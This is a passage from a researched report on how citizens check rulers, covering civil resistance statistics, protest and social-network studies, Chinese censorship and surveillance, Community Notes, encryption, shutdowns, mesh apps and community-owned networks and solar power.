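Montenegro's tribes traditionally refused to let any man rule over them, and they resisted central government in a conflict between 1796 and 1850. Then, according to Boehm, the leader of their confederation used brute force and the tribal system collapsed. The tribesmen still knew one another and still hated taking orders, but the leader had become strong enough to rule them anyway.

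People have sometimes been able to check much stronger rulers. Boehm cites a survey by the anthropologist John Beattie of African kingdoms whose rulers had real authority. Their subjects could withhold contributions, move away or rebel, and some kingdoms had councils that could scold a ruler or depose him. These kings were far more powerful than any of their subjects, so informal checks can survive a good deal of inequality. But the kings lived on what their subjects gave them and slept among people who might turn against them. If machines guarded a ruler and produced his income, he would not depend on his subjects for either.

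## Statistical and field studies of protest, communication and surveillance

Modern governments are far stronger than those kings, but they too have depended on what their subjects gave them. Since 1900, people in hundreds of campaigns have tried to bring down a government by withholding their work, money and obedience, and researchers have counted how often they succeeded. Other researchers have used chance facts, such as where lightning strikes or where a company founder's classmates grew up, to measure what phones and social networks add to protest.

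### How often civil resistance has worked

Civil resistance means unarmed methods of forcing change, such as strikes, boycotts and mass protests. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared it with armed struggle in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), using 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a region. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its whole stated aim within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the mainly violent ones.

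The definition of success sets strict limits on timing but doesn't cover what happens afterward. Iran's 1979 revolution counts as a nonviolent success because it removed the Shah, although the clerics who replaced him soon concentrated power in their own hands.

According to Peace Magazine's summary, Chenoweth attributes the difference mostly to the size of the movements. Larger movements win more often, and more people will join if they don't have to fight. Police and soldiers are also less likely to shoot at unarmed people.

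Campaigners choose their methods, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. They may stay peaceful where the government is already weak and take up arms where peaceful protest looks hopeless. Nonviolent campaigns would then do better even if nonviolence made no difference. Chenoweth and Stephan took account of differences between governments, but researchers cannot assign methods at random. Their list also leaves out groups that never grew large enough to count as a campaign, such as a group whose members the police arrest at their first meeting. The 53 per cent success rate therefore describes movements that had already solved much of the coordination problem.

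The encyclopedia article *Erica Chenoweth* reports that, in the same data, every campaign with the active participation of at least 3.5 per cent of the population succeeded, as did many smaller ones. In a country of 40 million, that threshold would be 1.4 million people. Chenoweth later identified two campaigns that passed it and failed: an uprising against the Sultan of Brunei in 1962 and the protests in Bahrain that began in 2011.

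The 3.5 per cent figure is a poor target for organisers. Few campaigns have grown so large, and a perfect record in a small group proves little. If 15 campaigns each had an 18 per cent chance of failing, all 15 would succeed about one time in twenty. People also join a movement because it seems to be winning, as in Granovetter's model of crowds, so a turnout of 3.5 per cent may partly be a sign that the government is already losing control.

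### Why fewer campaigns succeed now

Around 2000, about 70 per cent of protest movements demanding a change of political system succeeded. In the decade after 2010, only 8 per cent of violent revolutions and fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent ones succeeded, according to Peace Magazine. Chenoweth's early figures for the 2020s were lower still, at about one in six, though some of those campaigns had hardly begun. Armed struggle is not a solution to the decline, since nonviolent campaigns used to succeed about twice as often as violent ones and after 2010 succeeded about four times as often.

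Greater brutality does not explain the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success rate well. Peace Science Digest reports that 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013 met with mass killings, compared with 68 per cent of violent ones, and that such killings had recently become rarer. Governments have used smaller-scale lethal violence more often, against 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. That increase could hardly have halved the success rate by itself.

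Chenoweth suggests that governments have become more skilful at countering resistance. Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists three methods: keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and strengthening the government's claim to be legitimate. The first two directly undermine the coordination that resisters need.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth points out that the movements have also become smaller and rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes. Peak participation has averaged 1.3 per cent of the population since 2010, compared with 2.7 per cent in the 1990s. A demonstration creates common knowledge of how many people object, but a government can often wait until the crowd goes home, whereas a strike costs the government or its supporters money every day it lasts.

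Part of the decline in success rates may come from a change in which movements try nonviolent methods. Suppose ten strong movements each have a 60 per cent chance of success. If their example inspires ten weak movements with a 10 per cent chance each, the overall rate falls to 35 per cent, although no movement's prospects have worsened. Waging Nonviolence mentions a similar possibility, that many of the groups now adopting nonviolent methods lack the skills to use them well. Counts of successes and failures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

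### What a social network added in Russia

Movements since 2010 have had far better means of communication than earlier ones but have succeeded less often. Much else changed over the same period, so the lower success rate doesn't show that the new tools are useless or harmful. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) instead compares cities within one country at one moment, using the protests against fraud in Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011. On the first weekend after the vote, people demonstrated in 133 of the 625 cities in the sample.

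Cities with younger, more educated residents might have both more protesters and more users of VK, Russia's largest social network, so simply comparing cities with many and few users would be misleading. The researchers therefore used differences in VK's early spread that were unrelated to politics. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and personally approved the first accounts. Most belonged to fellow students, who then drew in friends and relatives back home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years gained users earlier and still had more of them in 2011. The number of students a city had sent several years earlier or later made no such difference.

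Using only this accidental variation, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. Their method assumes that nothing else about a city's politics varied with the number of students it sent in those particular years. They tested this assumption on protests from before VK existed, in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 and 2005, and later VK use did not predict them. They published an online corrigendum in 2023, so anyone relying on the exact estimates should consult both it and the paper.

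The evidence suggests that VK worked by making protest easier to organise rather than by spreading damaging facts about the government. Cities with more VK users gave the government's side more votes in the elections of 2008, 2011 and 2012, and posts on the network were not hostile to the government on average. A few weeks before the 2011 election, people in those cities were also less likely to tell pollsters that they would join a protest. VK apparently helped people who were already angry to find one another once they had a reason to protest.

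The researchers also looked at cities whose residents were divided between VK and Facebook. Two users picked at random will be on different networks half the time if the city's users are split evenly, but 18 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of them are on one network. Among cities with the same total number of users, the more divided ones had fewer protests, although the effect was only clear in larger cities. People discussed the fraud widely on both networks, so the residents of a divided city knew the facts but were less able to reach one another.

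That result complicates the case for spreading power by replacing one large platform with many small ones. A dozen independent networks are harder to capture, but they may leave a city's residents unable to see who else is ready to act. Connections between networks, such as those Buterin and Tang favour, would reduce this trade-off.

The Russian government kept power. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months later, and by 2014 Durov had lost control of VK to owners friendly to the Kremlin. The study measures how much an independently run network increased protest, but it does not measure how much protest restrained the government.

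### Mobile phones and hard times in Africa

VK had little effect on protests in cities where few people used it. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) found that mobile phones also had little effect in Africa when the economy was doing well. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared phone coverage with reports of protests between 1998 and 2012. To separate the effect of phones from other causes, they used lightning, which damages phone masts and so slowed the spread of coverage in stormy areas. They checked that lightning had no relation to protests before mobile phones arrived.

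On average, mobile phone coverage made no difference to the number of protests. But when a country's economic growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was stronger in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. Most of the phones could only make calls, send texts and reach the most basic internet services, so people did not need advanced tools to organise.

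Manacorda and Tesei used surveys to test whether people protest because others do. They estimated that if the share of fellow citizens protesting rises by 10 percentage points, each person becomes about 6.5 points more likely to join. If that held at every stage, a grievance that would by itself bring out 1 per cent of people would end with nearly 3 per cent protesting, as each group of newcomers drew in others. Threshold models predict this pattern. The influence of other protesters is harder to establish than the effect of phone coverage, because neighbours may protest together for a shared reason, such as a factory closure, rather than because they influence one another.

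### What Chinese censors remove

If coordination is the main danger to a government, its censors should worry more about plans to gather than about complaints. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, tested this by downloading millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could reach them, then checking which ones disappeared. Censors removed posts about events that could bring people together, including posts that supported the government, but harsh criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies did not make removal more likely.

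That study could only examine posts that had appeared at least briefly, and many sites hold some posts for review before publishing them. The same three researchers therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts written by native speakers. Some posts concerned events such as a village protest over farmland taken for a golf course, and others concerned policies such as fines for driving through a yellow light. Within each topic, some posts supported the government and others criticized it. Because the researchers assigned posts to accounts at random, a difference in deletion rates had to come from the content.

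Posts about protests and other collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to end up missing. Whether a post praised or attacked the government made almost no difference. King and colleagues suggest that criticism helps the leadership by revealing which local officials are corrupt or incompetent before anger builds up. When people report an abuse, the leadership can replace the official responsible. If it does nothing, the censors still prevent those people from acting together.

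Other researchers have qualified the claim that censors allow criticism. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, showed sample articles to about 60 media professionals and found that they would tolerate complaints about public services but tended to block challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule. They were far more likely to block an article that contained both. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined the 2013 result by considering official consultations, in which the government asks for public comment. Allowing criticism it has invited is weak evidence that a government tolerates criticism in general. The experiment also measured only whether posts survived, so it would miss criticism that people never posted because they feared arrest.

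In 2013 the censors relied on a great many people. Two-thirds of the sites used automatic review, which held back 40 per cent of all submitted posts, but its keyword lists were very poor at separating posts about protest from posts on other subjects. In some cases they caught more posts for the government than against it. Human readers corrected these mistakes, and King and colleagues estimated that private firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 such readers. Any of these readers might leak an instruction or quietly let a post through. With language models that can interpret the meaning of posts, censors could do much of the same work with far fewer people.

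### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

Both the censors and the threshold models assume that people are more willing to protest if they expect others to. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Hong Kong, where supporters of democracy marched every year on 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow participants they thought would say yes. About 17 per cent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, and two weeks later they asked all the students whether they had gone.

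The news had opposite effects on different students' expectations. Those who had guessed below 17 per cent learned that the march was more popular than they thought, and those who had guessed above it learned the reverse. The percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of marchers:

| Student's earlier guess | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
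| Below 17 per cent | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17 per cent | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Because students were randomly assigned to receive this news, it must have caused the difference, unless the difference arose by chance. Chance is hard to rule out in the first row, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The second row is much stronger statistically, but the whole experiment depends on 37 marchers among 1,234 students.

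Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons. A student may think a march that is already large enough doesn't need her. She may expect the police to crack down harder on a bigger crowd. Or she may want to show her friends how committed she is, and attending a small march shows this better. Likewise, if one of the 100 officials hears that 60 colleagues have signed a refusal, she may decide they don't need her signature.

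The threshold model can still be right elsewhere. Cantoni and colleagues think their result fits long-running movements in places with some civil liberties, such as Hong Kong at the time. People who miss one annual march can go to the next, but they have much stronger reasons to wait for others to join a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or put its participants in prison. That may explain why the African surveys suggest the opposite, although those surveys provide weaker evidence of cause and effect.

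The experiment gives two more reasons for caution about polls and pledges. Only 3 per cent of the students marched, though 17 per cent had planned to, so a ruler or organiser relying on stated intentions would have expected nearly six times as many marchers as turned out. Few of the students could have known that a bookseller who was due to lead the march would withdraw that morning after threats. Students also hid some of their opinions. When asked directly, 22 per cent said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights. The researchers gave other students a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody's answer revealed which ones. By that method, support was about 39 per cent. The gap measures what Kuran called preference falsification, in a city where people could still speak fairly freely.

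### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Surveillance could weaken protest even where people want to join and can reach one another. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in Chinese data from 2014 to 2020. They combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest with records of facial recognition purchases by local police and security agencies, taken from a database of almost three million government contracts.

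Unrest led agencies to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it. The estimate was even larger when the researchers used only unrest that followed from local weather, which makes it less likely that a hidden local trend caused both the unrest and the purchases.

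It is harder to show that the purchases worked. The districts with the most unrest buy the most technology, so a simple comparison could make surveillance look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead examined how weather that usually goes with unrest affected different districts. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in districts with one standard deviation more facial recognition. Where agencies had also bought cameras, the effect was about half as large, while cameras without the software made no clear difference.

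The weather in this design varied by chance, but purchases of facial recognition did not. A district that bought it might also have had better-organised police or a more capable government. To check for this, the researchers looked at AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies, and found no statistically clear reduction in unrest. Districts with more past unrest also did not respond differently to the weather. The finding is therefore fairly good evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest, though the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. It does not show whether people stayed at home because they were afraid or because the police had already detained those most likely to start a protest, who would be the best targets under Granovetter's model.

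Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their data end before language models could read and summarise a whole city's messages. Facial recognition mostly identifies people who have already gone outside, whereas software that reads messages might identify them while they are still deciding whether to protest.

Two other findings are relevant to how long such a system could last. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Firms that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending after protests thus helped fund the tools that made later protest harder, and some of those tools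 went to other governments.

### Governments that need fewer people

Large campaigns have won partly because soldiers would not shoot, officials stopped working and businesses turned against the ruler. Every government in Chenoweth and Stephan's data needed people to fight for it, run its offices and pay for it, though some needed their own citizens less than others did. The 53 per cent success rate in those data therefore cannot be a forecast of how campaigns would fare against a government that machines defend and finance.

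The two exceptions to the 3.5 per cent rule, Brunei and Bahrain, support this reasoning. Both were small monarchies that lived largely on oil, and both used foreign forces against their own people. Brunei called in British troops, and Bahrain called in Saudi and Emirati forces. Their rulers therefore depended unusually little on local taxpayers and soldiers. Two cases are not proof, and outside help might have saved a poorer ruler too, but both failures are what one would expect if leverage matters more than numbers.

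Hong Kong is a third example. In 2003, about half a million people marched against a proposed national security law, and the city's government withdrew it. In June 2019, even larger crowds protested against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. The police counted 338,000 people at the peak of one march, about 4.5 per cent of the population, and the organisers claimed nearly two million. The city's government dropped that bill as well. A year later, Beijing imposed a national security law directly, and the annual marches ended. Beijing did not depend on Hong Kong's people for soldiers, and it depended on their economy much less than before. The city's output was about a tenth of mainland China's in 2003 and about a fortieth in 2020. China's leaders and their attitude to dissent had also changed over that period, so the decline in economic dependence is not the whole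 explanation.

The foreign soldiers in Brunei and Bahrain could have refused their orders, and their own governments could have called them home. A ruler with automated forces would face neither risk. Most governments are still far from having such forces, so the historical record, adjusted for the fall in protest success since 2010, remains a reasonable guide to how protests against them will fare. It becomes a worse guide with each job a government automates, and the drop in police hiring in China suggests that some jobs there have already been automated.

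## How tools for shared knowledge, private communication and self-reliance perform in use

Protesters in Russia, Africa and Hong Kong relied on networks that others had built for different purposes. Some of the purpose-built tools that Buterin, Tang and others favour now have enough users for researchers to measure the tools' effects.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

In Community Notes, the correction system on X, a volunteer writes a short note about a misleading post, usually with a source, and other volunteers rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what counts as a correction.

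Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the calculation. For each volunteer u and note n, the system predicts a rating between 0 (not helpful) and 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is the volunteer's generosity. The two f terms place the volunteer and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. i_n is the note's helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared politics explains. Every hour, a computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings so far. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

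Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for every volunteer, and each volunteer sits at either −1 or +1 on the scale. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the formula fits when i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.5, so the note stays hidden even if nine in ten raters are on the side that likes it. If each side's ratings of another note average 0.8, its i_n is 0.6 and its f_n is 0, and X can show it.

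The real calculation is stricter with notes that have few ratings. It treats each note as if it started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so the second note would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40. With an average of 0.7 instead of 0.8, it would need 36. This stops a few friends from publishing a note on their own, but it also means notes take longer to publish.

Readers who see a note can infer that people from both camps accepted it and that other readers see it too, so the correction is close to common knowledge.

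### Late notes and missing notes

Between November 2025 and August 2026, X received 857,256 Community Notes and showed 91,670 of them, or about 11 per cent. Meta's similar system shows about 6 per cent. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the first four years of X's system, 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note never had one shown.

Some of the hidden notes are bad, but others stay hidden because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met the main conditions apart from the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed it with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent got no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

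Notes also tend to arrive after most people have seen the post. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while the average post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. Part of that delay passes before anyone writes the note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) puts the median time from writing to approval at 6.2 hours and the average at 21.7 hours, because some notes take days to be approved.

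Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured how much the delay weakens the effect of notes. They tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 and compared those that received notes with a weighted mix of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Notes reduced reposts by 46.1 per cent after they appeared, but by only 11.6 per cent over the whole life of the post. This implies that about three-quarters of the reposts expected without a note had already happened when it appeared. If the same note had appeared halfway through those reposts, it would have cut the total by 23 per cent.

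Published notes can also disappear as more ratings come in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes later disappeared, more often on posts about politics or health and on posts by verified accounts. This is a serious weakness in a check on power, because a leader's supporters can keep a true accusation from appearing by refusing to rate it helpful. The rule that protects minorities from the majority also gives each large camp something close to a veto.

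Reusing old notes can save time. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a rival network to X, for 340 claims that had received notes on X, and found 140 of them. For almost half the matching Bluesky posts, a suitable note already existed when the post went up. Their automatic matching system was right about 73 per cent of the time, so people would still need to check its choices.

### What AI-written notes changed

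Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes, although people still rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such system for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all scored the AI notes higher on average. But X showed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes, probably because the AI could start only after users had flagged a post, and late notes attract fewer ratings.

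The shares were reversed across all AI writers. The table's figures cover September 2025 to March 2026 and come from the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notes shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share judged helpful among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

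AI writers can choose easier posts, so the first two rows do not prove that they write better. The last row suggests that AI relieved the shortage of notes but not of raters. Still, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X's owner, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes X shows each day rose by 86 per cent in the first year of AI writing.

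The same report shows that note writing has become concentrated among a few contributors. In June 2026, a single AI writer run by the company itself produced 52 per cent of the notes on display. A month earlier, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had found that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes.

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that rating is also concentrated, with about 20 per cent of raters supplying 80 per cent of the ratings. The busiest raters were more partisan than the rest. When the researchers reran the system without some of these raters, the set of visible notes changed substantially, and often depended on a few dozen users. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes how coordinated raters could fake agreement between camps, and reports that X has introduced countermeasures.

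Publishing notes sooner would make some manipulation easier. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already shown. The rule would have published 35,945 more notes. In his tests, it cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4 to 5.6 per cent, but raised the share that five accounts could push into view from 4.0 to 17.7 per cent.

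X's owner could change the rules or end the programme. However, X publishes the code and the ratings, while Meta keeps its version closed. Outsiders can therefore repeat X's calculation and have a good chance of noticing if the company tampers with the result. Nudo and colleagues used the published code and ratings to expose the system's weaknesses.

### A citizens' assembly on scam advertisements

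Taiwan's 2024 assembly on fake advertisements that used famous people's faces to sell bogus investments led to a measurable result, and Tang offers it as a model of quick feedback. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, only 1,760 of the 200,000 people invited sent usable replies, and the organisers chose participants from among them to match the population by age, sex and region. Because so few people volunteered, the assembly may have had a larger share of people with a strong interest in the subject than the public does.

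On 23 March 2024, the participants met online in 44 groups. According to Tang, their ideas included digital signatures for advertisements and making platforms liable for victims' full losses. Tang says more than 85 per cent were happy with the final package, and the others told the organisers they could live with it. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law that July. Advertisers must now use their real names, and platforms must remove fraudulent advertisements by a deadline. In 2025 the government fined Meta NT$16 million, about US$533,000, for breaking the law (Taipei Times, 2025).

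Fake celebrity advertisements fell from over 30,000 a week in May 2024 to under 1,000 a week one year later, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It is unclear how much the assembly contributed to this fall. The cabinet was already drafting the law, the ministry credits AI scanning, and DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, credits a wider campaign by several agencies. Reported fraud of all kinds fell much less, from 19,000 cases a month in 2024 to 15,000 in July 2025. Scammers have also continued to advertise, and Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026).

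Most of the public's early tips came from 28 people. By July 2026, eight citizens had each filed more than 10,000 reports, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Like the alert observer in Kinateder's model, a few vigilant people can supply information for everyone. But they could not punish Meta themselves, and their reports led to fines only because of a law.

### What encryption hides and what it leaves in view

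A campaign against scammers benefits from publicity, but people who plan to refuse an order may first need to talk in private. End-to-end encryption is the main tool for that. Only the phones at either end hold the decryption keys, so neither a dishonest employee nor a court can get the contents of messages from the messaging company's servers.

The company may still know who wrote to whom, when, how often and from where. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, collected call and text records from more than 800 volunteers, without the contents, and could work out some people's relationships and medical conditions. In the earlier example of 100 officials, a ruler who could not read the messages might still notice that one official had contacted 30 colleagues in an evening, and so know whom to arrest first. Messaging services differ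 in how much of this information they keep. Signal, a non-profit messenger, has answered American subpoenas with little more than the date an account was created and the last day it connected.

Encrypted messages are also exposed on the phone, where they have to be decrypted for people to read them. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, copies messages from the phone. In 2019 it reached about 1,400 phones through a flaw in WhatsApp. Police who seize an unlocked phone can read the messages without spyware.

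Encryption can't keep a conversation private from someone who is added to it by mistake. In March 2025, the American national security adviser mistakenly added a journalist to a Signal group in which senior officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. The journalist could read the group's messages even though the encryption worked as designed.

### Shutdowns and mesh networks

A government that cannot read messages can still block them by shutting down the internet. In *Emboldened offenders, endangered communities*, the digital rights group Access Now (2025) and its partners counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, more than in any earlier year of their records. Myanmar and India accounted for over half.

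Mesh apps are supposed to keep people connected when this happens. The best known is Bitchat, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released in July 2025. It sends messages between phones by Bluetooth and doesn't need a mobile signal or an account. When Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that September and young people protested, the app's developers reported nearly 50,000 downloads there. In January 2026, Uganda cut off public internet access two days before a presidential election, and Bitchat rose to the top of the country's app charts. One of the developers said it had been downloaded about 400,000 times in Uganda.

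These numbers are weak evidence of how many messages got through. A Bluetooth link between phones often reaches only about 30 metres, and Bitchat passes a message along at most seven links, or about 210 metres. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of working, a seven-link chain works 48 per cent of the time. A packed square has many alternative chains, but a village or quiet suburb may have none. People also have to install the app before the shutdown starts or get a copy from someone who already has it.

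Some mesh apps have been unsafe. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 and opponents of Myanmar's 2021 coup downloaded one called Bridgefy. *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (Albrecht et al., 2021) showed that an attacker could track Bridgefy's users, read their messages and use one specially made message to bring down the network. Dorsey warned at Bitchat's launch that no outsider had reviewed its security.

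In Nepal, an ordinary public channel probably mattered more. Protesters gathered in a group of more than 100,000 members on Discord, a chat service. After the prime minister resigned, they debated who should lead the country, and a poll there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister. Everyone in the group could see what the others supported. The poll did not decide the matter alone, because the army and the president also had to agree.

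Iran's government cut nearly all internet access on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and security forces killed thousands of people. Some Iranians got news out through smuggled terminals for Starlink, a satellite service, which the government tried to jam. Starlink belongs to one private company, so people who use it to escape state control depend on that company instead.

### Laws on encrypted messages

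Governments can also use the law to weaken encryption without shutting down the network. In January 2025, Britain ordered Apple to make encrypted cloud backups accessible to the authorities. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users.

The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let authorities order messaging services to search for images of child abuse. A service that cannot read messages would have to search them on the user's phone before encrypting them. Supporters argue that without such searches, encrypted services shelter abusers. Opponents reply that software able to search for one kind of picture can search for others, such as a protest leaflet. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the proposed law. In November 2025, the EU's member states dropped compulsory scanning from their joint position but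 kept voluntary scanning.

Russia blocked Signal in 2024, restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, and since September 2025 has required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messenger. Determined users can often still reach other apps, but an informal check also depends on the cautious majority. If most people use the messenger that came with their phone, the few who avoid it are easier to identify.

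### AI that finds weaknesses

Encryption depends on nobody knowing how to solve certain mathematical problems quickly, and AI has begun to test whether that holds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude found better attacks on two encryption-related methods, one of them in a deliberately weakened form. The attacks did not affect systems in use.

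In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies' researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because these flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the American government's "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

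Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have restricted access to the research. This makes it harder for criminals to repeat the work, but it also means that two companies and one government know more about the internet's weak points than anyone who depends on it. Their statement followed a week of conflicting warnings, which rattled markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

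In response, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can count on such discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). Another cryptographer, Matthew Green, had argued after the July findings that the timing was fortunate, because the world is replacing its encryption anyway and AI can test the new methods before everyone relies on them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

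Users of private messengers are better protected than many others against decryption by future quantum computers. Signal began adding post-quantum protection in 2023 and Apple's iMessage in 2024, and users get it by updating their software. An update cannot protect older messages if someone has already stored encrypted copies, so a dissident's conversations from 2020 may become readable while she is still at risk.

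Breaking into the machines at either end of an encrypted conversation is usually easier than breaking the encryption, and AI has also become better at breaking into machines. The UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strengthened defences (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, December 2026). Both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

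If break-ins become that cheap, a ruler could target every member of an opposition group instead of only its three leaders. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, as Buterin hopes. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A large company can use its own staff and AI systems to prepare, but many mesh apps and village networks depend on a few volunteers.

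### Networks and electricity that communities own

Some communities have built their own communication networks. In Red Hook, a waterfront district of Brooklyn, residents had a small wireless mesh network when Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012. It kept working while commercial services were down, and up to 300 people a day used it to find help and reach relatives. Guifi.net, a network in Catalonia that its users own together, had more than 25,000 working connection points by 2015.

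In 2013, the Mexican mountain town of Talea de Castro set up its own mobile phone network because the big companies thought it too small to serve. Residents paid about 40 pesos (three dollars) a month for unlimited local calls. Other villages in Oaxaca followed, and in 2016 the regulator licensed their association to use the airwaves. Although the town could run its network without a company's consent, it still needed the state's, because anyone can locate a radio mast by its signal.

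All these networks buy their connection to the wider internet from someone else. If a government cuts that link, neighbours can still talk to one another and share what is stored locally, but they cannot reach the next province.

Home solar has a similar hidden dependence. Most rooftop systems switch off when the grid fails, so that they do not send current into lines that crews are repairing. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, a sunny day, many households' panels stopped too. To keep using solar power during a blackout, a house needs equipment that disconnects it from the grid, and usually a battery.

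Solar panels with batteries can be a good fallback during power outages. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of Behind-the-Meter Solar-plus-Storage*, Gorman and colleagues (2022) simulated three-day outages across the United States. Panels with a small 10-kilowatt-hour battery could run a refrigerator, lights, internet equipment and a well pump in nearly every county. With heating and cooling added, the same system met 86 per cent of the need on average, and one with a battery three times the size met 96 per cent.

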